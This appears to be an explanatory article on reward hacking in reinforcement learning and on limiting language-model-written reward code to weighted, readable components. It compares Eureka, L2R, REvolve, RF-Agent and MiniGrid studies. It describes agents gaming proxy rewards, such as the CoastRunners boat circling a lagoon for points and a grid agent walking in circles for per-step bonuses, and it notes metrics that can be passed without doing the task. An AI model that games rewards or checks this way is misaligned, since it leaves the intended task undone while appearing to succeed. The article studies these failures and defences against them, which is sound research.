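# Restricting reward functions to weighted, interpretable components as a defence against reward hacking

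## Dense rewards, reward hacking and the proposal to restrict the reward

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A reward function gives a numerical score to the result of each action the program takes, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Reward functions are hard to write, and when one doesn't match the designer's intention, training can produce a program that collects a lot of reward but leaves the task undone. Researchers call this reward hacking. One proposed defence is to have the designer only set the weights on a fixed list of readable components, such as distance covered or energy used, instead of writing an arbitrary formula. The designer may be a person or a language model.

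### Rewards and returns in a small grid

Suppose a robot starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the goal cell in the opposite corner. The robot is the agent. Its position is the state, its four possible moves are the actions, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses a move in each state. After every move the agent receives a single number called the reward, which here is 1 for entering the goal cell and 0 for any other move. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time.

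Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes the shortest route of 8 moves has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A robot that takes 12 moves has a return of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route, although the reward function contains no term for speed. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average return.

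The robot's reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only when the robot completes the task or a large part of it. This does little harm on 25 empty cells, because a robot that moves at random will soon reach the goal. It can do more harm in larger tasks. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a sparse reward on a grid puzzle called DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and then reach a goal. On a 5×5 grid, agents succeeded in 99.8% of episodes by the end of training. On an 8×8 grid, with the same rules and the same amount of training, they succeeded in 2.3%.

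Until an agent first succeeds, every episode has a return of zero, so training has no basis for preferring one move to another. Even then, a single reward of 1 at the end of a long episode doesn't show which earlier moves contributed to the success.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way, for instance 0.2 for picking up the key. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, but the researcher still judges it on R alone. Shaping rewards are typically dense, meaning that the agent receives feedback at most or all steps. The gains can be large. On the 8×8 puzzle, shaping rewards that a language model wrote and then revised raised the success rate to 97.6%. In a food-gathering game where several agents must act at the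 same moment to collect anything, *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success in 0.1% of episodes without shaping and in more than 94% with it.

Some systems instead replace R with a new dense reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from shaping because the task reward is no longer part of the agent's learning signal. Reward code written by language models is used both for shaping and as a replacement for R.

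A sparse reward is easy to specify and leaves an agent few ways to earn it other than doing the task. But a dense reward requires the designer to decide what every intermediate step is worth. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that each added shaping component gives the policy something else to exploit.

### Reward hacking and the boat race

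The true reward is a reward function that expresses what the designer wants, and often nobody has managed to write it. The proxy reward is the imperfect substitute that the agent trains on. Misspecification is any mismatch between the two. Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave the task undone.

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the others, but they trained the agent on the game's score. CoastRunners gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found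 an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

Here finishing the race is the true reward and the score is the proxy. The placement of the targets made the reward misspecified before anyone trained an agent on the game, but the hacking began only when an agent discovered the lagoon. A weaker agent might never have found it and might have looked well behaved as it followed the course from target to target, so good behaviour from one agent is weak evidence that the reward is right. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) draw the general lesson that a very good learning algorithm can find an intricate solution to a slightly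 wrong reward, where a poorer algorithm would settle for something closer to what was intended.

Krakovna and colleagues also treat the targets as a shaping reward, which was supposed to guide the boat along the course and ended up changing which policy was optimal. On that reading the learning algorithm did nothing wrong. Circling really did have the higher return, and more training would have produced better circling. (Theorists have since given hackability a formal definition, which asks whether any change of policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the true one.)

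### Three restrictions

If the fault lies in the reward function, one response is to limit which reward functions a designer can produce. Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) describe *LLM-ALSO*, a system in which language models adjust the shaping rewards of cooperating agents. Instead of writing "arbitrary dense reward code", the model may choose only among weighted combinations of interpretable task components. They write that this keeps the search readable and reduces unconstrained reward hacking. Their design restricts vocabulary, combination and form, and a designer could adopt any of these restrictions without adopting all three.

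Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, define the set of rewards a designer could write before any restriction as all functions that assign a number to a state and an action. In practice, this includes any program that runs on the environment's variables and returns a number. For the grid robot, suppose the environment also tracks a battery and there are two defined components, `closeness`, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, and `battery`, the share of charge left, from 0 to 1. Each restriction then allows only a subset of all possible programs as rewards.

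| What the designer may write | An allowed reward for the grid robot |
|---|---|
| Any program (free-form reward code) | `reward = 2 if x > old_x and step % 3 == 0 else -bumps` |
| Restricted vocabulary: only the named components, in any expression | `reward = closeness**2 if battery > 0.5 else -closeness` |
| Restricted combination: only weights on the components | `reward = 0.7*closeness + 0.3*battery` |
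| Restricted form: only differences of a potential, added to the task reward | `reward = task_reward + 0.9*phi(new_state) - phi(state)` |

The free-form line gives 2 points for moving right on every third step and otherwise subtracts the number of collisions. No sensible designer would want it, but it is a valid program, so it belongs to the set.

A restricted vocabulary prevents the designer from using the coordinates, the clock and the collision counter. L2R, a system that Yu and colleagues published in 2023, takes roughly this approach. One language model describes the desired motion by filling in a template, and a second turns the description into calls to a hand-made set of reward functions and fills in their parameters. The vocabulary does not restrict how the components are combined. The example in the table uses only approved components, but it penalises the robot for being near the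 goal whenever the battery is at half charge or below.

A restriction on combination closes off that kind of expression. With components φ₁ to φₙ, the only rewards left are sums of the form

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

and the designer chooses the weights w. All the rewards obtainable in this way from one fixed list make up a component family. Often, as in the system of Wu and colleagues, the weights must also be non-negative and add up to one. Non-negative weights stop the designer from turning a component into its opposite. A sum of one fixes the overall scale, so that if every component lies between 0 and 1, the reward does too. The family is then very small compared with the set of all programs. For the grid robot a single number between 0 and 1 describes every member, since the weight on `closeness` determines the weight on `battery`, and a list of six components leaves five numbers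 to choose. Somebody still has to write the components, of course, and the program inside one of them can be as long as its writer likes.

A single reward function does not always show whether its designer was restricted to weighting a fixed list of components. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 wrote free-form reward code for simulated robots. One reward printed in the paper, for turning an object in a robot hand, ends in a weighted sum, as a restricted reward would: 0.5 times a rotation term, plus 0.3 times a distance term, minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. In revising an earlier version, GPT-4 had changed a constant inside the rotation term, rewritten the formula of the distance term and added the spin penalty. Under a fixed list, it could have changed only the weights.

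The restriction on form concerns how a signal enters the reward. It requires a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually meant as progress, and it allows only shaping rewards of the form

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

Suppose Φ is `closeness` and the robot stands four moves from the goal, where `closeness` is 0.5. A step forward takes it to 0.625, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.625 − 0.5, or about 0.06. If the robot pushes against a wall and stays put, the shaping reward is −0.05. Under the weighted sum in the table, the robot would instead receive 0.35 from the `closeness` term for every move it stood there. The potential form is attractive because, by a 1999 theorem, it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged under standard conditions.

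Whether a shaping reward takes the potential form is independent of which components it uses. A distance bonus can use the same distance signal with or without that form, and in the grid-world tests of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), none of 20 runs using the bonus without the potential form learned the task. A potential can also come from outside a list of named components. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), it is a score between 0 and 1 that a language model returns when prompted.

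Every component family is a subset of the rewards that its vocabulary allows, and the set of potential-based rewards partly overlaps both. Wu and colleagues work in the overlap. They define the potential as a weighted sum, Φ = w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ. Because the potential form only subtracts and scales, the shaping reward is also a weighted sum, with each component replaced by its discounted change from one state to the next. A separate number scales the whole shaping reward.

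### Restricting a reward and testing it

A designer can also guard against bad rewards by trying them out. Li and colleagues write the problem of reward design as

R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises F(A(R)).

Here 𝓡 is the set of allowed rewards, A(R) is the policy that a fixed learning algorithm produces when trained on R, and F (no longer the shaping reward) is a task metric such as the success rate. Restricting a reward means shrinking 𝓡 before training. Testing a reward means training an agent on it, measuring F, and adopting or discarding the reward based on the result.

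A reward can be restricted without being tested, or tested without being restricted. Eureka placed no restriction on the reward code but tested it heavily. In each search, the language model wrote 16 candidate rewards per round for five rounds, and a task metric that the model could not alter scored each resulting policy. A designer who picks weights by hand from a fixed list and trains once has restricted the reward but has not tested it. Testing can reject a bad reward of any form, but it requires a training run per candidate and detects only misbehaviour that affects the metric. Restriction adds no compute per candidate, but it takes no account of what the trained agent does.

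Many recent systems both restrict the reward and test changes to it. Wu and colleagues first confine the language model to their component family. They then train short trial branches with each proposed change, compare them with a branch that keeps the old reward, and choose which to keep by a fixed rule rather than by the language model's judgement. If the agents in such a system behave well, finding out whether the restriction or the testing is responsible requires a comparison in which one of them is missing.

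### Why the question has become pressing

For most of the history of reinforcement learning, people wrote reward functions by hand. Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners in the field reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Language models that could write working code made it possible to automate some of this work. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes several such systems, including Text2Reward, which writes reward code from a description of the goal with a person in the loop, and Eureka, which also automates the revision.

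The newest systems also automate the search strategy. Li and colleagues describe one in which a language-model agent reads the scores, error messages and term-by-term training curves of all earlier candidates, decides what to try next and writes the next batch of reward programs. When they examined an earlier style of search on seven robot-hand tasks, they counted 684 candidate rewards, 77% of which neither improved on the best so far nor entered any later prompt. Few people would read that many reward programs closely, whereas a list of weights is quick to check.

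The 1999 theorem also does not cover free-form code of this kind. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* names Eureka and Text2Reward as systems in which a bad output from the language model can change the optimal policy. It recommends that designers either use the potential-based form or justify using something more general.

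## Eureka: the case for letting a language model write any reward code

The main argument for leaving reward functions unrestricted is that free-form code has often trained better agents. Two systems from 2023 used GPT-4 to design robot rewards. L2R had it fill in a fixed set of terms, while Eureka let it write any program. Eureka did much better on difficult tasks, and it relied on testing to keep out bad rewards.

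### Language to Rewards

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, give every reward in L2R the form

R = −(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ).

Each n is a penalty that grows as some quantity moves away from its target, and each w is a non-negative weight. One penalty grows with the gap between the height of the robot's body and a target height. The researchers wrote the penalties in advance, and the language model sets the weights and the targets, so it has a little more freedom than a designer who may set only weights.

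L2R uses two language models. Given an instruction such as "spin fast", one describes the motion and the other sets the reward's weights and targets. A planning program then searches for movements that score well under the reward and updates its plan at every step, so the robot needs no reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tested L2R on 17 tasks, using a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a robot hand. L2R reliably solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model could only combine ready-made movements.

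The fixed terms did not prevent every mistake. When Yu and colleagues removed the model that describes the motion and told the system to open a drawer, the remaining model often included a reward for the drawer being open but left out the term for moving the hand to the handle. That term was on the list, but the system did not require the model to use it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that fixing the terms made the system more stable but somewhat less flexible. For instance, L2R could not express a reward that changes over time, and each type of robot needed its own template. They said later research should aim to design rewards reliably from scratch.

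### How Eureka works

Eureka appeared four months later. For each task it goes through these steps:

1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent can observe, such as positions and speeds. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards, but no list of terms.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
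3. Eureka trains a new policy on each working program.
4. A task metric, such as a humanoid robot's forward speed, scores each policy. Eureka keeps the program whose policy scored highest.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning program, its score and a record of how the value of each component changed during training. It writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats.

With five rounds in a search and five separate searches per task, Eureka can try 400 programs on a single task.

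GPT-4 can use the record of component values to diagnose problems with a reward. In one search for a reward that would make a humanoid run, the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200 during training, while the upright-posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the posture term was having little effect. It changed a constant inside each term to bring their values closer together and added a penalty for energy use. The task score then rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

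Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka without the component values, giving GPT-4 only the task score. The average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Readable components therefore helped Eureka, even though GPT-4 didn't have to choose them from a fixed set.

### The results, and what the comparison with L2R isolates

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Twenty of the tasks required a pair of robot hands, for example to throw an object from one to the other or to open a bottle. The researchers who designed each task had also written a reward function for it. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. They also used a reward from Eureka to train a simulated hand, in two stages, to spin a pen.

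Both headline figures need qualification. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks, or 83%, so the share seems to include ties. The average uses a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the task metric and 1 is the result of the expert reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because Eureka scored far above 3 on a few tasks. The results also come from the best of the five searches, not a typical one. However, the training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which if anything put Eureka at a disadvantage.

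L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and much worse on tasks with robot hands. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to L2R's lack of expressiveness. But a full Eureka search has 80 programs and four rounds of feedback, while their version of L2R had 16 attempts and no feedback. They therefore also compared L2R with Eureka's first round, in which GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards without feedback. Eureka still did better, so the extra attempts and feedback cannot explain the whole difference.

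Eureka and L2R still differed in other ways. Ma and colleagues gave every L2R term the same weight, although choosing weights is part of the original L2R system and the designer's entire job in a component family. GPT-4 could read the simulator's code when it wrote rewards for Eureka, but for L2R it had only a template and a list of functions. For the two-handed tasks, those functions covered little more than the distance between two objects and the difference in their orientation.

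Some of the terms were also a poor fit for the task. One L2R reward for the humanoid penalised any departure from a target speed of 3.6, although the task was to run as fast as possible. This reward scored 0 on the scale above. The comparison shows that this list of terms, with equal weights, was too limited, but not how well a better list with carefully chosen weights would have done.

### A cleaner test of expressiveness

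Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, took expert-written rewards for six robot tasks and removed every conditional statement (code of the form "if this, then that"). This left a plain sum of terms, produced without a language model or search. The simplified rewards trained agents about as well as rewards written by GPT-4 on three short tasks, such as lifting a cube, but failed on the three harder tasks.

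The expert reward for pushing a chair to a marked spot shows why conditions matter. While the chair is far from the spot, the reward increases with the chair's speed towards it. Once the chair is close, the reward increases as the chair comes to rest. A single weight on the chair's speed can't do both, because a positive weight rewards the robot for keeping the chair moving after it arrives, and a negative weight penalises the robot for pushing it there.

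This is good evidence that some tasks need more than a sum of simple terms, but it does not rule out weighted components. Whoever writes the components could put the condition inside one of them, for example by rewarding movement far from the target and stillness near it, and the designer would only have to weight it. But the component writer would need to foresee the stages of the task, and would take on much of the work of reward design. Xie and colleagues also do not mention adjusting the weights after removing the conditions, so the simplified rewards may not have been the best available sums.

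Some free-form rewards combine terms in ways that no set of weights can reproduce. One of Eureka's programs for turning an object in a robot hand multiplies a rotation term by a distance term, so the contribution of each depends on the other. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to improve existing expert rewards. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. If they are right, letting a language model adjust only the weights restricts it in the part of reward design where it could help most.

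Xie and colleagues also supported free-form code by showing that it could handle a wide range of tasks. Without any human feedback, GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Some of these tasks involved objects such as chairs, whose surfaces the simulator represents as clouds of points. A free-form program can measure the distance from the robot's gripper to the nearest point on the chair, whereas the L2R functions treated each object as a single point.

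### Selection by a task metric as a defence

Free-form code can contain serious errors, and a later study of grid puzzles found generated code that rewarded an agent for walking in circles. Eureka guards against such errors with the task metric. Suppose GPT-4 writes a reward for the speed of a humanoid's legs, and the agent learns to lie on its back and kick. The reward climbs throughout training, but the robot doesn't move forward. It scores close to zero on the metric, so a reward program that produced even a slow walk would replace this one.

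This defence works because the metric is separate from the reward. A simple record of success or failure is often too sparse to learn from, but it can still rank trained policies well. Nobody has to find the error in the code or predict how an agent might exploit it. Unusual rewards can also survive selection. A few of Eureka's best programs were negatively correlated with the expert rewards (they tended to be high when the expert reward was low), yet they trained better policies.

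But the code Eureka selects can still contain mistakes. The hand-turning program that multiplies its terms scored 1.45, compared with 1 for the expert reward, despite what looks like a mistake. A fingertip more than 0.1 units from the object earns the full distance reward, while one within that range usually earns less. A separate penalty for distant fingertips has the opposite effect. A careful reader would probably have rejected the program, but Eureka kept it because the trained policy did well. A policy trained with a different learning algorithm might have exploited the mistake.

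Selection also works only if at least one of the 16 candidate programs is good, and it can detect only failures that lower the metric. In the kettle task, the instructions are to pour water into the bucket, but the metric counts a success whenever the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. A policy that held the spout there and never tipped the kettle would still count as successful. The metric here is a proxy for pouring, and a search through hundreds of programs selects for whatever raises it.

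### Human judgement in place of a metric

Ma and colleagues recognised that a metric may be missing or may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with written comments from a person who watched the humanoid run. The resulting humanoid ran more slowly than the one from the standard search, so it would have scored lower on the original metric. But its gait was steadier and safer, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

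Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue that Eureka faces a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone able to write a good metric for a task such as driving could arguably write a good reward too. Their system, REvolve, therefore has people select the rewards. GPT-4 writes each reward as a sum of components, but it decides how many there are and what each one computes, so the code is still free-form.

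In every round, REvolve trains 16 policies. Ten people each watch 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better behaviour in each pair. An Elo system, the method used to rate chess players, converts their choices into scores. The viewers also tick boxes for what was good or needs improvement, and GPT-4 uses this feedback when it revises a reward program. Eureka revises only the best program from the previous round, but REvolve keeps a varied population and sometimes combines components from two programs.

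Hazra and colleagues tested the system on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. A new group of people compared the final policies. For driving, the Elo scores were:

| Driver or reward | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 |
| REvolve with human judgements | 1575 |
| REvolve with a hand-written metric | 1529 |
| Eureka with human judgements | 1499 |
| Eureka with a hand-written metric | 1411 |
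| Expert-written reward | 1397 |

Human judgement improved both systems, and REvolve's policies also did best on the hand-written metrics. However, the results come from only two random seeds because training took so much computing time. The driving experiment had seven rounds, and one round took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

A further driving test shows that a hand-written metric can give similar scores to drivers who perform very differently. Hazra and colleagues trained new policies with the winning reward in heavier traffic, where an episode could last 1,000 steps. The human driver completed all 1,000, while the REvolve policy lasted 135 on average. Yet their metric, which combines factors such as collisions, speed and distance, gave the human 0.75 and the policy 0.68.

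People can also notice a failure that the reward's author did not anticipate. In a cube-stacking task, Xie and colleagues watched a robot place one cube on another and then keep holding it. The reward gave about 3 points per step for holding the cube in position and 5 for a finished stack, but a robot that opened its gripper lost most of those 3 points until the cube had settled. GPT-4 revised the program after a comment that the robot should release the cube. After a second round of comments, the success rate in the better runs had risen from zero to nearly 100%.

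Human judgement is still a proxy for the true reward. Viewers can assess only what appears in a short clip, and they may miss rare accidents or prefer behaviour that merely looks competent. Relying on human judgement also slows selection, since people must watch new videos in every round.

### Newer systems and less flattering averages

The results from 2023 and 2024 relied on versions of GPT-4 that are now old. Later work has found that a typical search does much worse than the best one, and has also improved the search method.

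Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove the need for a human-written metric. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model writes its own metrics from a description of the robot and the task. Three evaluation programs, each with its own metric, then vote on the best reward. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, mainly with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Each run was a complete search that produced one winning reward, which they then judged by human-written metrics, using training seeds that the searches had not used.

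| Task and measure | Default human reward | Eureka: average / best of 10 | LEARN-Opt: average / best of 10 | LEARN-Opt with a human metric: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.46 |
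| Pole on a cart, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 / 4.52 | 5.59 / 3.40 | 6.88 |

On average, both systems did worse than the default human reward on all five tasks, though each system's best run out of ten beat it on four. Someone who runs a single search should therefore expect a reward worse than the human one, even after the search has rejected dozens of candidates. Larger models did not remove the problem, since almost all the models that Cardenoso and Caarls tried averaged below the human baseline.

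The best-of-ten results also depend on human-written metrics, which LEARN-Opt was designed to do without. Cardenoso and Caarls used these metrics to identify the best run, so a user without them could not pick it out in the same way. When the researchers also supplied a human metric during the search, the average improved on four of the five tasks. On the ant task, it rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the spread between runs shrank from 2.50 to 0.41. A good metric seems to have helped there mostly by preventing very bad outcomes.

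Cardenoso and Caarls also found signs that a search can overfit. The rewards LEARN-Opt selected for the ant task produced an average speed of 6.27 with the random seed used in the search, but 5.30 with new seeds. The gap was similar when the search used a human metric, although Eureka showed no such gap. Some selected rewards may therefore have scored well partly because of the particular training run used to select them.

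The other advance is a better search. In Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, the language model still writes free-form code, but the system stores every program in a tree. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances revising high-scoring programs against exploring neglected ones. GPT-4o, or its smaller version GPT-4o mini, may change a program's structure, adjust only its weights, borrow from successful programs elsewhere in the tree or try a different idea. (Some other systems leave the weights to a separate numerical search.)

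Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent, Eureka and an automated version of REvolve on seven tasks, with 80 reward programs per method. The average scores, with the expert reward again scoring 1, were as follows.

| Language model | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |

One task, opening a cabinet, strongly affects these averages. Its expert reward scored only 0.11 on the task metric, so modest gains become very large on the relative scale. Without this task, the GPT-4o averages fall to about 1.19 for Eureka, 1.11 for REvolve and 1.34 for RF-Agent, which still leads but by less. All three methods allow free-form code, so the differences between them come from how they search and use feedback. This is a reason not to attribute all of Eureka's original success to expressiveness.

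Gao and colleagues also tested ten harder tasks with two robot hands, allowing 512 programs per task. On three of them, including stacking blocks, Eureka and REvolve achieved less than half the success rate of the expert rewards, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. RF-Agent still chose its programs by a task metric, and every program required its own training run, which Gao and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

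## MiniGrid: generated rewards that pay an agent for walking in circles

Eureka and its successors discard most of the reward programs they try, and their published results show little about how those programs failed. Wang and colleagues studied such failures directly by having a language model write reward programs for small grid puzzles. They sorted the faulty programs by type and tested whether the model could repair a program after seeing the results of training an agent on it.

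### The puzzles and the reward programs

Wang and colleagues used nine puzzles from MiniGrid, a standard collection of small grid worlds, along with four simulated robot tasks. DoorKey is the puzzle with a key, a locked door and a goal square. In KeyCorridor, the agent must pick up an object behind a locked door, and the instructions give no clue to where the key is, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page. In LavaGap, the agent must cross a room through a gap in a strip of lava. The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of the grid. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and open a door.

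For each puzzle, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description and wrote a Python function that ran after every action. The function could read the agent's position, what it was carrying, the number of steps so far and a short text about events such as opening a door. It could also store notes until the end of the episode, which let it give one-time bonuses, such as a reward of 0.2 the first time the agent picks up the key and nothing for later pickups.

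Wang and colleagues ran this free-form reward code in a sandbox that blocked most of Python's built-in functions but did not limit what the code could reward. They prompted the model to use one-time bonuses and keep them small compared with the reward for reaching the goal, but it did not always do so.

The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each agent trained for 3,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.99. Wang and colleagues repeated the main MiniGrid conditions with ten random seeds, each with its own generated reward program. They measured success over the last 100 episodes.

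### How the generated programs failed

The most damaging failures included what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which the reward function gives a small reward at every step, or every step of some common kind. These small rewards add up to far more than the reward for finishing the task.

Other programs treated MiniGrid's action numbers as compass directions, but 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "step forward". Some relied on information that the environment did not provide. Such programs may run without an error and still reward the wrong event.

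A few programs had bonuses too small to guide the agent. These were hard to identify because an agent may also fail to learn from a good reward.

Misreading was the more common fault on the grid puzzles, and flooding on the robot tasks. The researchers labelled the programs themselves. A language model that labelled them separately agreed with the researchers in 32 of the 34 cases it assigned to flooding or misreading, but in only 71% of cases overall.

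### The arithmetic of 0.02 per step

One program for the 8×8 DoorKey puzzle added 0.02 to the reward for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward but solving the puzzle in only about 5% of episodes.

The bonus looks harmless next to a goal reward of nearly 1. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page gives the reward for success as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit),

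and an agent that runs out of time gets 0. The limit on the 8×8 grid is 640 steps, according to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), which works through an example where the agent reaches the goal in 18 steps and earns 0.9747. (The limit appears to be ten times the number of squares, since *StructRL* (2026) lists 360 for the 6×6 version.)

Each extra action before reaching the goal therefore reduces the task reward by 0.9 ÷ 640, or about 0.0014. A forward step gives the agent a bonus of 0.02, roughly 14 times as much. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more bonuses.

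Suppose one agent solves the puzzle in 18 actions, at least two of which are not forward steps because it has to pick up the key and open the door. Another agent walks around the squares of a 2×2 block, alternating forward steps and turns, until time runs out. A third walks around the edge of a 3×3 block, turning only once for every two forward steps.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Forward bonuses | Total | Return with γ = 0.99 |
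|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle in 18 actions | 0.97 | at most 0.32 | at most 1.29 | at most 1.12 |
| Circles a 2×2 block for 640 actions | 0 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| Circles a 3×3 block for 640 actions | 0 | 8.54 | 8.54 | 1.34 |

Without discounting, the return from the tighter circle is about five times that of a fast solution, and the return from the wider one is more than six times as high. Discounting shrinks the gap because most of the bonuses come late in the episode. With discounting, the tighter circle's return is slightly below the highest a solution could have, but the wider circle's is still above it.

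An untrained agent is also far more likely to discover circling than to solve the puzzle, because it earns its first forward bonus within a few moves but rarely reaches the goal by chance. Even at the end of training, agents without shaping succeeded in only 2.3% of episodes. The agent with the forward bonus did no worse, so the bonus did not spoil a policy that would otherwise have worked.

### When generated shaping helped and when it hurt

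Wang and colleagues compared five conditions: no shaping, a program generated in one attempt, a program the model revised after diagnosis, a reward written by a person, and a general-purpose bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table gives average success rates for the first four, with the standard deviation across seeds where the spread is large. The bonus, which is not shown, averaged below no shaping on all three puzzles in the table.

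| Reward | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Generated in one attempt | 58.3% (± 47.3) | 31.2% (± 37.1) | 38.2% |
| Generated, then revised | 97.6% | 86.7% (± 28.5) | 54.4% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% (± 17.8) | 63.1% |

The average for a single attempt on DoorKey is misleading because the wide spread means some programs worked very well and others hardly at all. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated programs and five training seeds. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of program, although with so few programs the plausible range was 66% to 100%.

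Generated shaping made agents worse at LavaGap, and revision recovered only part of the loss. On FourRooms, where an agent must find a goal across several rooms, agents succeeded in 27.2% of episodes without shaping and in 18% to 23% with a generated or human-written reward. Both puzzles are mostly about navigation, so they may have fewer useful milestones to reward with a one-time bonus. Adding a dense reward by default can therefore reduce performance even if no agent exploits it.

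### Repairing the code instead of restricting it

The remedy that Wang and colleagues tested leaves the model free to write any program. An agent first trains on the program for a trial run of 500 episodes. If it succeeds in at least 95% of them, the program is ready. Otherwise, a script checks the results against fixed thresholds:

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it reports reward hacking.
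- If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it reports that the shaping is too weak.

The script also has a rule for stalled learning, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in these trials. The model then receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, which includes an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. It can revise the program up to three times before a new agent trains on the final version.

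In one DoorKey run, the first program gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. It also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door, so the agent could collect more reward by waiting. The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The model removed the per-step bonus in its first revision, and success rose to 67%. After further changes, an agent with a full training run reached 99%.

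A success rate of 29% is too high to trigger either automatic warning, so the model must have made its most important correction using only the code, the results and the standing list.

The final program in that run gives a reward of 0.2 for the first key and 0.3 for opening the door, and it subtracts 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed on the same square for more than 60 steps. It also records how far across each room the agent has travelled, but the printed code never uses this record to change the reward. Wang and colleagues still list the tracking among the improvements, which shows how easy it is to misjudge which parts matter, even in a program of fewer than 50 lines.

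### How much of the gain comes from diagnosis

Extra training does not explain the improvement. When agents without shaping trained for 4,500 episodes, the most that the revision method could use, they solved the larger DoorKey puzzle only 4.7% of the time. Agents that trained for the extra episodes with a reward program generated in a single attempt reached 57.9%.

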